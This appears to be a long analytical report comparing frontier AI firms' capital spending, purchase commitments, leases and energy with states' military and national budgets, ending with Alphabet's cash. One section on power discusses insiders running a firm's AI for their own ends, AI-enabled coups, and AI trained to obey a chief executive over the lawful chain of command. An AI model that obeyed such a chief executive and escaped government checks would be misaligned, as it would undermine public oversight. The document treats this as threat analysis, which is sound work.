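# Capital, data centers and energy of frontier AI firms compared with the resources of states

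## What is being compared, and what it means to redeploy a holding

Frontier AI firms are the companies that develop the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its parent company, Alphabet), Meta, and xAI, a division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The group also includes Microsoft and Amazon, as major backers of OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest of these companies each spend around $200 billion a year on buildings, chips and power equipment, which is more than most states spend on defense, and they are now often compared with states. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Segal at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, compares the $3.3 billion that the US government put into non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Segal considers the firms' reach comparable, in some respects, to that of countries.

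Suppose the chief executive of a firm spending $200 billion a year wanted to put a tenth of that money into something other than data centers, such as a political movement, a private security force, or an AI project that the board knows nothing about. Whether anyone inside the firm could do that depends on what the firm holds, what contracts it has already signed, and who would have to agree.

Part of the difficulty is that no single company owns the whole chain. Developers train and sell the models. They run them on AI chips, which come mostly from Nvidia, with Broadcom and AMD also large suppliers. Most of the chips sit in data centers run by hyperscalers, the largest data center operators (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), or by smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Landlords own many of the buildings, and they borrow from bondholders, banks, insurers and private credit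 funds. Private credit funds negotiate loans directly with borrowers and keep them until they fall due. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), puts private credit loans to AI-related companies at over $200 billion, up from almost nothing. About 46 percent of these loans are secured, meaning the lender can take particular assets if the borrower fails to pay.

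Companies also fill several of these roles at once. Alphabet develops models, designs chips and runs a large cloud business. It has also backed about $17 billion of leases for bitcoin-mining companies that are building data centers, according to Morgan Stanley research summarized in 赵's *AI资本局* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

### Flows, stocks and obligations

A flow is an amount per period, such as a year's spending. A stock is what a firm has on a given day, such as cash, buildings and chips. An obligation is a promise to pay.

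Comparisons between firms and states often mix stocks and flows. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, observe that Google, Amazon and OpenAI are valued above the GDP of many small countries. A valuation is a stock, the price investors put on all the shares, while GDP is a year's flow of production. The valuation also belongs to the shareholders, though a firm can turn some of it into cash by selling new shares. Aldasoro and colleagues describe such sales as potentially costly for projects of this kind.

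Capital spending is the money a firm spends in a period on long-lived assets. As a rule of thumb, a quarter of the capital spending on a new data center goes on the building and three quarters on the equipment inside it. Free cash flow is the cash a firm's operations bring in minus its capital spending. When free cash flow is negative, the firm has to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares.

An invented firm, Halden, shows how far the measures can diverge.

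| Halden's accounts | Kind | $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash from operations this year | Flow | 100 |
| Capital spending this year | Flow | 120 |
| Free cash flow this year | Flow | −20 |
| New borrowing this year | Flow | 30 |
| Cash at year's end (40 at the start) | Stock | 50 |
| Buildings, chips and equipment at year's end | Stock | 240 |
| Debt | Obligation | 60 |
| Orders for chips and equipment not yet delivered | Obligation | 180 |
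| Leases signed but not yet begun | Obligation | 90 |

Halden's headline spending of $120 billion a year has already gone into chips and buildings. Next year Halden expects $110 billion from operations, but it must pay $80 billion for equipment as it arrives and repay $10 billion of debt. If management stopped every other purchase and used all $50 billion in the bank, it could direct $70 billion elsewhere (50 + 110 − 80 − 10).

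That is still an enormous sum, but redirecting it would leave Halden with no reserve and mean it had stopped ordering anything new, which lenders and shareholders would notice quickly. The sum also depends heavily on the delivery schedule. If $150 billion of equipment were arriving next year instead of $80 billion, Halden would have nothing to redirect, even with the same headline budget.

### Promises to buy and borrowed buildings

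Halden's undelivered orders are purchase commitments, which are signed promises to buy goods or services later. Sean (2026) writes in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, a newsletter guide to the hyperscalers' filings, that these are easy to miss. The buyer has not yet paid or received anything, so the amount appears in a footnote and not on the balance sheet. For example, Amazon had agreed by September 30, 2026 to buy $159.6 billion of property and equipment, with $63.9 billion of that due in 2027.

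Such totals are hard to compare across companies. Where a price or volume can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum it might owe, while Amazon and Meta count the minimum. Microsoft's filing for the same quarter gives no total.

Some orders are also much easier to cancel than others. Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel. According to Deloitte, American accounting rules reserve the term "firm purchase commitment" for a binding agreement with an unrelated party that fixes the price and timing and makes backing out expensive enough that the buyer will probably follow through.

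A take-or-pay, or minimum-payment, contract makes backing out expensive because the buyer owes a set sum whether or not it uses what it bought. In the AI business, the term usually refers to a customer's promise to pay for a reserved block of chips even if they sit idle. Sean (2026), in *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment*, warns that similar wording in a footnote can describe either money a company is owed or money it owes. A cloud company collects under its customers' take-or-pay contracts and pays under its own purchase commitments to suppliers.

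These contracts also back loans. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from multi-year minimum-payment contracts, including one with Microsoft, and uses them to support the debt on its data centers. As 赵 notes, this makes the contracts very hard to renegotiate. A customer who wants to leave has to deal with both the supplier and its lenders.

The building may belong to a special-purpose company, which is set up separately to own one asset and borrow against it. In the usual arrangement, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), investors put in some money as owners and the special-purpose company borrows the rest, largely from private credit funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or a contract for the capacity. Its payments service the debt, most of which stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. BIS calls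 this "shadow borrowing".

Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana works this way. Its special-purpose company raised $27 billion in loans and $3 billion of equity from the investment firm Blue Owl, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* Meta signed a four-year lease starting in 2029, which it can extend to 20 years, and agreed to cover a shortfall for the lenders if it leaves early. This promise is a residual-value guarantee, which covers part of the loss if an asset is worth less than agreed when a lease ends. Meta judged that it would probably never have to pay and recorded no liability. Meta can therefore leave after four years, but it may have to pay a lot to do so, and it cannot sell the building in the meantime.

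### Watts and watt-hours

Energy deals also require distinguishing watts, which measure power at a given moment, from watt-hours, which measure energy used over time. In an example from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*, a 40-watt bulb burning for five hours uses 200 watt-hours. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a billion.

*Capacity vs. Energy*, a primer from the grid operator ISO New England, explains that a power plant's capacity is the most it can physically produce at once. A data center's capacity in watts is how much power it can draw, which roughly determines how many chips it can run. A one-gigawatt data center uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours, in a year at full load, and half that at half load. Announcements may well list unbuilt data centers alongside working ones, though the unbuilt ones use no energy and run no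 chips.

The distinction between capacity (watts) and energy (watt-hours) also matters for control. Under a power purchase agreement, a firm signs a long contract to buy a plant's energy on agreed terms, but someone else still owns and operates the capacity.

### When a holding is redeployable

A holding is redeployable if the people who control it can put it to a different use soon, without another party's consent and without losing most of its value. It is committed if a contract or law already reserves it for someone else or for one use.

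The word "redeploy" comes from the economics of investment, where it has a narrower sense. In *The Asset Redeployability Channel*, Kim and Kung (2017) measured how usable assets are within and across industries. More redeployable assets recovered more of their value and traded more actively second-hand. After shocks that raised uncertainty, firms with less redeployable assets cut investment more. In research on corporate strategy, Sakhartov emphasizes managers' discretion to move resources from one market to another in *Investigations into redeployability of corporate resources*.

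Resale value and managers' discretion both matter for a firm's political weight, but neither covers consent. A warehouse of chips might fetch a good price and still be useless to a chief executive whose lenders can veto the sale. Four questions bring this out:

1. Who owns the holding?
2. Who has a prior claim on it?
3. Who could stop a change of use?
4. How fast could someone make the change?

Halden owns $50 billion in cash, but suppliers and lenders expect $90 billion from it over the coming year, so much of the cash is already committed. The board could block a large transfer, but once it agreed, the money could move within days.

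Halden's chips are different. Suppose it owns them outright and customers have reserved most of their computing time. The customers could sue if the service stopped, but they could not physically prevent an engineer with the right access from switching the chips to another task, and the switch might be complete before a court heard of it.

Suppose Halden leases a data center from a special-purpose company. Halden cannot sell or mortgage the building, and the lenders have a claim on the rent for years, but Halden's staff decide what software runs inside. The building is therefore close to useless as a source of money, but quite possibly redeployable as a place to run AI. Whether a holding is redeployable depends on what the person redeploying it wants it for.

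### Three meanings of turning a holding toward power

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. Singh and Reuel define it more broadly to include any ability of a firm or state to influence, constrain or enable the other. Their definition suits a survey of relations between companies and governments, but it would also count an ordinary hiring decision as power if it worried a finance minister. Three narrower meanings are easier to test against a firm's holdings.

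**Buying political influence.** This covers campaign donations, lobbying and advertising, and it is cheap by the standards of these firms. In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, AI billionaires spent more than $29 million, according to ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), a column by Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management. A firm with a $200 billion budget spends that much in about an hour and a quarter. A sliver of spare cash, or a founder's personal fortune, is enough, and it hardly matters whether anyone could repurpose a data center. (Money does not guarantee the result. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed.)

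**Running AI systems for an insider's own ends.** An executive or a small group could use the firm's models and chips for purposes that the board, the customers or the law would not allow. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra imagines police and armed forces that depend on one company's AI, which the company has trained to obey its chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command. Arguments about AI-enabled coups mostly concern this kind of misuse. It requires chips, a model and a few people with access. Little or no money has to leave the firm, so a lender watching its bank account might see nothing unusual.

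The British East India Company is the standard example of a company acquiring force and territory-like control. It collected taxes, minted coin and had its own courts, and its army of roughly 260,000 soldiers was about double the size of the British state's. No AI firm has anything similar, and getting it would take recruits, weapons and land, along with either a government's permission or the means to defy it. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argues that only states ultimately matter in international affairs, because what counts is the ability to project force. The East India Company's history partly supports this. Britain did nationalize the company and take over its army, but only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, when the company had ruled much of India for about a century. The company had also bought influence at home, where almost one in four members of the House of Commons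 in the 1770s were its shareholders or on its payroll.

There are roughly two views on how close today's firms are to any of this. One is that they already hold most of what a power grab would need, namely the chips, the models and the staff who run them. On this view, they still lack more capable AI, but if AI speeds up AI research enough, a company a few months ahead of its rivals could end up with systems that no government can check.

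The other view is that contracts tie up the firms' wealth. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal counted about $3 trillion in leases not yet begun and purchases not yet delivered at nine technology companies, roughly five times their capital spending over the previous year. 董, who reported the count in Chinese in *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*, writes that most of it is irrevocable. These commitments limit what a firm can buy next much more than they limit what its staff can run on the chips it already has.

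## Hyperscaler capital spending beside defense and national budgets

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Only the US government spends more than that on its military. China, in second place, spent less than half as much in 2025. Much of the gap depends on the year, the currency conversion and how much of a state's spending is counted.

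### What the firms plan to spend

| Firm | Plan in early 2026 ($ billion) | Plan in October 2026 ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (outside estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Together | 640 or more | 720–740 |

These figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the firms' announcements, and match the companies' own statements. Alphabet gave the range of $175 billion to $185 billion in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, and S&P Global (2026) recorded the increase in July. Amazon announced its $200 billion plan in February. It repeated the higher figure of about $220 billion in October (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave analysts the $170 billion figure on a call (Herrera, 2026,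 *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports Meta's October range.

The four definitions of capital spending differ slightly. Meta (2026) includes principal payments on finance leases, which work much like buying an asset on credit. Amazon's $220 billion is a cash figure. For the third quarter, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, gives $75.9 billion, while Fitzgerald, who adds finance leases, gets $78.7 billion. Microsoft's accounting year begins in July, so Hood's calendar-year figure covers parts of two accounting years. These differences change the total by no more than a few percent.

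A bigger caveat is that the firms have not yet spent the full planned amount. By the end of September they had spent a little over $515 billion. To reach the bottom of its planned range, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion in the last quarter, up from $51.4 billion in the third. Meta has to spend at least $49 billion, up from $34.9 billion. Microsoft has already cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity.

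A higher spending plan does not always mean more computers. When Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion in July, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the main reason was the higher price of memory chips, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Amazon's total also includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to the same article. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's capital spending, or about 65 percent.

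The four firms spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, working back from Fitzgerald's figures, about $250 billion in 2024. They expect to spend more again in 2027. Amazon told analysts "meaningfully more" and Alphabet said its spending would "increase significantly", but neither gave a number. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut quotes, expects $1.2 trillion, but her total is for technology infrastructure generally. (Her figure for 2026 is $790 billion.)

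### Beside the world's military budgets

The standard source for military spending is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its latest figures are for 2025 (SIPRI, 2026), so the table below divides the firms' capital spending in both 2025 and 2026 by military spending in 2025.

| Military spending, 2025 | $ billion | Four firms' 2025 spending ($410 billion) as a multiple | Four firms' 2026 plan ($730 billion) as a multiple |
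| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 2,887 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| United States | 954 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| China (estimate) | 336 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Russia (estimate) | 190 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Germany | 114 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| India | 92.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 89.0 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Ukraine (estimate) | 84.1 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 83.2 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| France | 68.0 | 6.0 | 11 |
| Japan | 62.2 | 6.6 | 12 |

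The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 almost exactly equals the $732 billion that China, Russia, Germany and India together spent on their militaries in 2025. Amazon's plan is larger than any military budget except those of the United States and China, and Meta's, the smallest of the four, is larger than Germany's.

The ratios depend heavily on the years compared. In 2025, the firms' capital spending equaled 43 percent of US military spending and was only modestly above China's. The 77 percent figure in the last column compares the firms' 2026 spending with 2025 military spending. Ratios using 2026 figures for both will probably be a little lower, since most large states are also raising their military budgets. If China's spending grows by 7.4 percent again, the firms' multiple of it will drop from 2.2 to about 2.0. The firms' spending is growing much faster, by about $320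 billion in one year, while world military spending rose by roughly $80 billion in 2025 after inflation.

American military spending is about to change more than most countries'. SIPRI attributes its fall in 2025 mainly to a sharp cut in military aid to other countries. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress authorized about $901 billion for national defense in its annual defense law, and the 2025 tax and spending law added roughly $150 billion over several years. For fiscal 2027, President Trump called for $1.5 trillion, about double what the four firms plan to spend in 2026.

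Converting budgets into dollars at market exchange rates, as SIPRI does, also makes the firms look larger beside states such as Russia, where soldiers and shells cost far less than in the United States. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, estimated in its *Military Balance* for 2025 that Russia's military spending in 2024 was about $146 billion at market rates and about $462 billion after adjusting for local prices. With that adjustment, Amazon's capital spending falls from just above Russia's military spending to less than half of it. Amazon does not benefit from low local prices in the same way, because it buys most of its chips at world prices.

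### Soldiers and servers

Most of a defense budget goes to people and to running what the armed forces already have. According to the White House budget office's historical tables, the US Defense Department spent about $318 billion on operations and maintenance in fiscal 2023, $184 billion on military personnel, and $142 billion on procurement, which covers ships, aircraft, missiles and other equipment.

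Capital spending excludes wages and running costs almost by definition, so defense procurement is a closer match for it than the whole defense budget. The firms look larger on this measure. Their planned capital spending for 2026 is about five times the Pentagon's 2023 procurement, and would still be nearly four times if procurement had since grown by a third. According to SIPRI, the US allocated $23.8 billion in 2025 to its two nuclear submarine programs, the Columbia and Virginia classes, an amount the four firms spend in about 12 days.

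But servers wear out faster than submarines. Alphabet put about 65 percent of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centers, with lives of seven to 40 years. 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending for the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. The US Navy plans to keep each Columbia-class submarine for about four decades. Ten years after it stopped buying submarines, a state would still have most of its fleet, while a firm that stopped buying chips would have written off nearly all the chips it had.

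Britain's $89 billion defense budget pays for a nuclear deterrent, a navy, and well over 100,000 people in uniform who follow the government's orders. Microsoft's $170 billion in capital spending pays for data centers and processors, but no soldiers. Capital spending therefore helps in estimating what AI a firm's insiders could run, but very little in judging whether the firm could hold a town by force.

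### Beside whole national budgets

Defense is only part of what a government spends. The next table uses official national accounts and budgets for 2025, converted at roughly the average exchange rates of the period. The American figures are the Treasury's final results for fiscal 2025, and the Canadian figures are from the federal public accounts for the year to March 2025. The figures for South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Poland are the budgets as first adopted, and actual spending differed.

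| Central government, 2025 | Spending ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Four firms' 2026 plan as a multiple of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 7,010 | 5,235 | 0.10 |
| South Korea | 473 | 458 | 1.5 |
| Canada | 394 | 368 | 1.9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 343 | 316 | 2.1 |
| Poland | 245 | 168 | 3.0 |

Amazon alone plans to invest nearly as much in 2026 as Poland's central government budgeted for everything in 2025. Each of the four firms plans to invest more than the total government spending of Algeria, a country of more than 45 million people. That total was about $100 billion, judging by SIPRI's report that the military took 25 percent of it.

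The table understates the spending of middle-sized states because it leaves out provinces, cities and many social insurance funds. The clearest case is Canada, where provinces pay for most hospitals and schools. All levels of Canadian government together spend more than twice the federal total, and more than the four firms combined. Russia's full public sector also spends more than the firms. Its military spending of $190 billion was 20 percent of government spending, so the total was around $950 billion.

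Capital spending is only part of a firm's budget. In July Meta expected total expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for 2026, including salaries, electricity, legal costs and depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment bought earlier. Because of depreciation, adding total expenses to capital spending would count some servers twice.

States have less freedom to redirect spending than the size of their budgets suggests. About three quarters of US federal spending goes to interest and to programs, such as pensions and health insurance, that continue without an annual vote. Interest was roughly $970 billion in fiscal 2025, more than the four firms' entire planned capital spending. The firms have also committed large future sums to leases and purchases.

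Companies and governments differ in who must approve their spending. A company's management sets capital spending with the board's approval, apart from money already committed to suppliers under signed orders. Amazon raised its plan by 10 percent between February and July without outside approval. An American president who wants 10 percent more for the military needs a majority in both houses of Congress, which usually takes most of a year to get. Shareholders can object to a company's plan, mostly by selling their shares, but Amazon kept to its plan after its shares fell about 5 percent following its October results.

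That speed applies to buying more of what a company already buys. Amazon's shareholders have tolerated $220 billion in capital spending because Jassy tells them it will earn a return, and Amazon can cite 39 percent growth in cloud sales as support (Amazon 2026). No one has tested how they would react if a tenth of that money went to something that earned no return.

### Ranking firms among the largest economies

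Amazon sold $201.9 billion of goods and services in the third quarter, or about $800 billion at an annual rate. Sweden's GDP is around $660 billion, judging from SIPRI's figures for its military spending in dollars and as a share of GDP. Does that make Amazon a bigger economy than Sweden?

People have argued over this kind of claim for a quarter of a century. In 2000 Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh of the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, ranked companies' sales alongside countries' GDP in *Top 200* and found that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. General Motors, with sales of about $177 billion in 1999, ranked just ahead of Denmark, with a GDP of about $174 billion. The finding spread widely, and updated versions still appear.

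GDP measures value added, which is the value of what a business produces minus what it bought from other businesses to produce it. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $5. Sales add up to $8, but GDP is $5, because the farmer added $1, the miller $1 and the baker $3. Ranking the baker by its $5 in sales credits it with the $2 of value that the farmer and miller added.

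In *Are Multinationals Really Bigger than Nations?* (2003), the Belgian researchers Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman redid the ranking by value added, using data for 2000. The number of corporations in the top 100 fell from 51 to 37, with only two in the top 50. In 2002, the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, calculated value added by summing each company's wages and benefits, pre-tax profit and depreciation. It found 29 corporations in the top 100. ExxonMobil ranked highest of these, at 45th, with value added of $63 billion, about the size of Pakistan's economy.

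Using value added instead of sales is the right correction, and it lowers the companies' figures considerably, but many companies remain on the list. If Amazon's value added were a third of its sales, it would be about $270 billion, or some 40 percent of Sweden's GDP. The one-third share is an assumption, though a plausible one for a company that resells so many goods.

Double counting is especially bad in AI because the firms sell so much to each other. When a developer rents computing time from Amazon, and Amazon buys Nvidia chips for the data center, much of the same money appears in the revenue of all three companies. Adding up the industry's revenue to compare it with a country would count that money several times.

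The same objection mostly does not apply to the tables above, because capital spending and military spending are both outlays on final purchases, which statisticians count in GDP after subtracting imports. The four firms' planned spending equals about 2.4 percent of US GDP, compared with 3.1 percent for the American military. Its contribution to US GDP is smaller than 2.4 percent because some of the spending is abroad and many of the chips come from Asia.

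Sales reflect how much business a company can give or withhold, which value added misses. A supplier that depends on Amazon for half its orders cares about Amazon's purchases, not its value added. That dependence gives Amazon real leverage over its suppliers, but it would be a stretch to equate this leverage with the size of an economy.

### What a state has besides its budget

The US Treasury collected $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025 from people and companies legally required to pay, whereas Amazon depends on customers who choose to buy and can stop. A firm that alarmed its customers or advertisers could lose revenue within a quarter, just when it needed the money for a fight.

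A government can also borrow in a currency it controls. The US federal government borrowed about $1.8 trillion to cover its fiscal 2025 deficit, more than twice the four firms' planned capital spending for 2026. If lenders hesitate, the central bank can buy government debt with newly created money, at the risk of inflation. Firms cannot do this, and investors can refuse to fund their shortfalls. Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion over the year to September. Some states have less of this advantage. Saudi Arabia ties its currency to the dollar, and poorer governments often have to borrow in dollars.

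States also have legal power over companies with far more money. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data privacy scandal, Gerut reported. Meta plans to appeal. The penalty equals about 18 percent of Meta's capital spending for a year, while New Mexico's general budget is about $11 billion a year. Meta can hire lawyers, lobby or withdraw its services, but it has no equivalent power over the state.

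### Do technology firms rival states?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who founded the consulting firm Eurasia Group, thinks that a focus on armies and budgets overlooks the power technology companies have gained. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that a handful of these companies had become geopolitical actors, a role held mainly by states for some 400 years. In his view, they set and enforced the rules in a digital space where people increasingly worked, shopped, argued and organized, and which governments only partly controlled. As one example, he cited Facebook and Twitter, which suspended a sitting president's accounts on their own authority after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

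Bremmer sorted the companies by strategy. Globalists want to sell everywhere and stay out of politics, national champions align themselves with a government, and techno-utopians expect technology to outgrow the state. Bremmer left open whether states would reassert themselves, share power with the companies or fade.

Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, replied within weeks in *Foreign Policy* with *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*. Walt accepted that the companies were influential but argued that states, unlike technology firms, control territory, raise armies and inspire loyalties that people will die for. Digital space, he added, depends on cables, servers and employees, all within some state's borders. He recalled that scholars had also predicted the decline of the state when multinational companies spread in the 1970s, but states had survived.

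Kenneth Waltz made a well-known version of this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He asked which would still exist in a hundred years, a list of states that included the Soviet Union and Uganda or a list of companies that included Ford and IBM, and bet on the states. The record so far is mixed. The Soviet Union lasted another 12 years, while Ford and IBM are still in business. Survival may also be the wrong test, because a company could do a great deal of damage in five years and then go bankrupt.

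The capital spending figures strengthen Walt's point about servers. In 2021 one could still picture these firms as mostly software businesses, able to move if a government became hostile. A company that spends $200 billion a year on buildings and equipment gives governments many more things to tax, inspect or shut down. Amazon's spending, which is comparable to a state's in the tables above, ties the company to specific sites in Virginia and Ohio.

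Bremmer revised the thesis in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), again in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the companies had grown more powerful but were fusing with the state rather than becoming independent of it. In China the state had brought its companies under control, while in the United States companies had more influence over the state. Elon Musk, for example, took a role in the Trump administration while running companies that depended on federal contracts and regulators. This version is harder to dismiss with Walt's arguments, because a firm does not need an army if its leader can help steer a government that has one. But Musk's case also shows how fragile such a position is. He left the administration at the end of May 2025, and within days he and Trump had fallen out and Trump was threatening to cancel his companies' contracts.

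The best evidence for Bremmer is a case in which a company's control of a service mattered more than its size. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted it for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. SpaceX's revenue that year was about $4.6 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal, while Ukraine's military spending was about $44 billion. With roughly a tenth of the money, SpaceX blocked a military operation because it controlled something that the Ukrainian armed forces needed at once and could not get elsewhere. Musk's decision stood, and the following year the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave a government more say over the terms.

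Milan Babic, Jan Fichtner and Eelke Heemskerk, political economists then at the University of Amsterdam, reached a similar view from the opposite starting point in *States versus Corporations* (2017). They ranked companies and governments together by revenue and found 71 corporations among the top 100. This method avoids the mistake of comparing company revenue with GDP, which measures value added. By the same measure Amazon, with revenue of about $800 billion a year, would now rank ahead of the central governments of South Korea and Canada.

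But they objected to treating corporations and states as rivals on a single scale, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and they did not conclude that corporations had overtaken states. A company that moves profits to a country with lower taxes can weaken one government while relying on the laws of another. Governments also own large companies, hold shares in many others, and use them to pursue aims abroad. On this account, the useful thing to know about a firm is which states it depends on and which depend on it, and its rank among the world's budgets is only a rough guide to either.

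## Alphabet and Meta: how much of the money is already promised

Alphabet and Meta pay for most of their data centers out of advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on outside investors and rented computers. Alphabet and Meta should therefore be the frontier developers most likely to have tens of billions of dollars to put into something new next year. But both now spend more cash than they take in and have signed contracts that run for decades.

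### Alphabet's cash and debt

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion, and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Profit looks healthier because it deducts only depreciation on new equipment, not the full price.

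Part of the shortfall came from two unusual outlays, a $5.2 billion European antitrust fine and an increase in Alphabet's stock of the AI chip systems it has begun selling to customers. But free cash flow was also negative in the previous quarter. Over twelve months it was still positive, at $19.7 billion, down 73 percent from a year earlier.

Alphabet raised far more than it needed to cover the gap. It raised $49.6 billion from shareholders in June, then borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter. Alphabet (2026) listed $101.1 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, about double what it was six months earlier. The new notes bring the total to roughly $130 billion.

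The terms of this debt give Alphabet's managers a lot of freedom. The notes are unsecured, so lenders have no claim on a particular data center. Alphabet issued them for "general corporate purposes", and lenders usually have no say in how a company spends the money from such notes. Some of the sterling notes are not due until 2126.

Alphabet has roughly $180 billion in cash and marketable securities, though this figure is a reconstruction and could easily be $20 billion too high or too low. The company began 2026 with about $127 billion. Over nine months, it raised about $80 billion by borrowing and $62 billion by selling shares. Its free cash flow was about negative $5 billion, and it spent about $35 billion buying Wiz, a security company, and Intersect, an energy developer. The estimate also allows $50 billion for dividends, taxes on employees' share awards and investments in other companies.

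The $180 billion excludes Alphabet's large stakes in SpaceX and in a private company. These stakes account for most of the $136 billion in gains on shares that Alphabet recorded in the first half of 2026. Alphabet could sell some of these shares, but it would owe tax on the gains, and a large sale would push the price down.

### What Alphabet has promised to buy

Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments against that cash on September 30, with $213.4 billion due within twelve months. According to Sean, $802.1 billion of the total comes from contracts with more than a year to run. Most of the remaining $122 billion is open purchase orders.

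The long contracts mainly reserve factory capacity for servers, chips and components through 2032. Others cover electricity until as late as 2054, generally with minimum payments and substantial early termination fees. Alphabet reports the maximum, so it may end up paying less than $924 billion.

Alphabet's spending commitments under long-term contracts rose by $95 billion in the three months to the end of June, reaching $707.0 billion. The increase was more than twice the cash its operations generated over the same period.

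Alphabet has signed a further $130.5 billion in leases that have not yet begun, mostly for data centers and energy, up from $85.2 billion in June. On its October earnings call, which Fitzgerald quotes, Alphabet gave a broader figure of $152 billion for such leases and "other obligations". The difference is probably mostly promised investments in other companies, which totaled $21.9 billion in June. Of that, $20 billion was promised to a single private company on the condition that it meets operational and financial targets by 2030.

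Alphabet has also guaranteed other companies' payments for data centers and power equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, puts these guarantees at $98.5 billion. If a tenant backed by Alphabet stops paying its rent, Alphabet has to cover it. Alphabet may never have to pay anything, but the tenants are mostly in the same business, so several could fail at once, probably in a year when Alphabet's own cloud sales are weak.

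### How much Alphabet could redirect in a year

The two estimates below cover the twelve months from October 2026. The low one assumes that Alphabet carries out its plans in full and raises no new money. The high one assumes that Alphabet stops every purchase it has not signed for, cancels some of those it has, and borrows as much as it did in the first nine months of 2026.

| Alphabet, October 2026 to September 2027 | Low ($ billion) | High ($ billion) |
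| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash and securities at the start | 180 | 180 |
| Cash from operations | +180 | +200 |
| Capital spending | −270 | −150 |
| Dividends | −10 | −10 |
| New borrowing | 0 | +80 |
| Reserve kept back | −50 | −50 |
| Available for something new | 30 | 250 |

In the low case, operations bring in the same amount as over the past year, and capital spending continues at about $68 billion a quarter, the rate Alphabet needs in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan for the year. That is a cautious assumption, since Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027. This leaves $30 billion to redirect after a reserve of $50 billion, but nothing if Alphabet wanted a reserve of $80 billion.

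The high case starts from the $213 billion due under contract. Some of that pays for electricity, video rights and parts for the chip systems Alphabet sells, and cash from operations already reflects these costs. If they come to $30 billion, and suppliers let Alphabet cancel or postpone a quarter of its open purchase orders, worth another $30 billion, about $150 billion of capital spending remains. Alphabet spent $160 billion over the past twelve months, so its capital spending would fall only slightly even if it placed no new orders.

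Without new borrowing, the high estimate falls to $170 billion. Both estimates exclude rent on leases that begin during the year, probably a few billion dollars, and assume that nobody calls on the guarantees.

So Alphabet could, in principle, find more money in a year than any state except the United States and China spends on its military. It could do this only once, because about $711 billion of its purchase commitments fall due after the first twelve months, most of them by 2031, or roughly $150 billion a year. Alphabet also has a $567.7 billion revenue backlog, mostly for cloud services that customers have ordered but not yet received. It would struggle to deliver those services if it stopped building.

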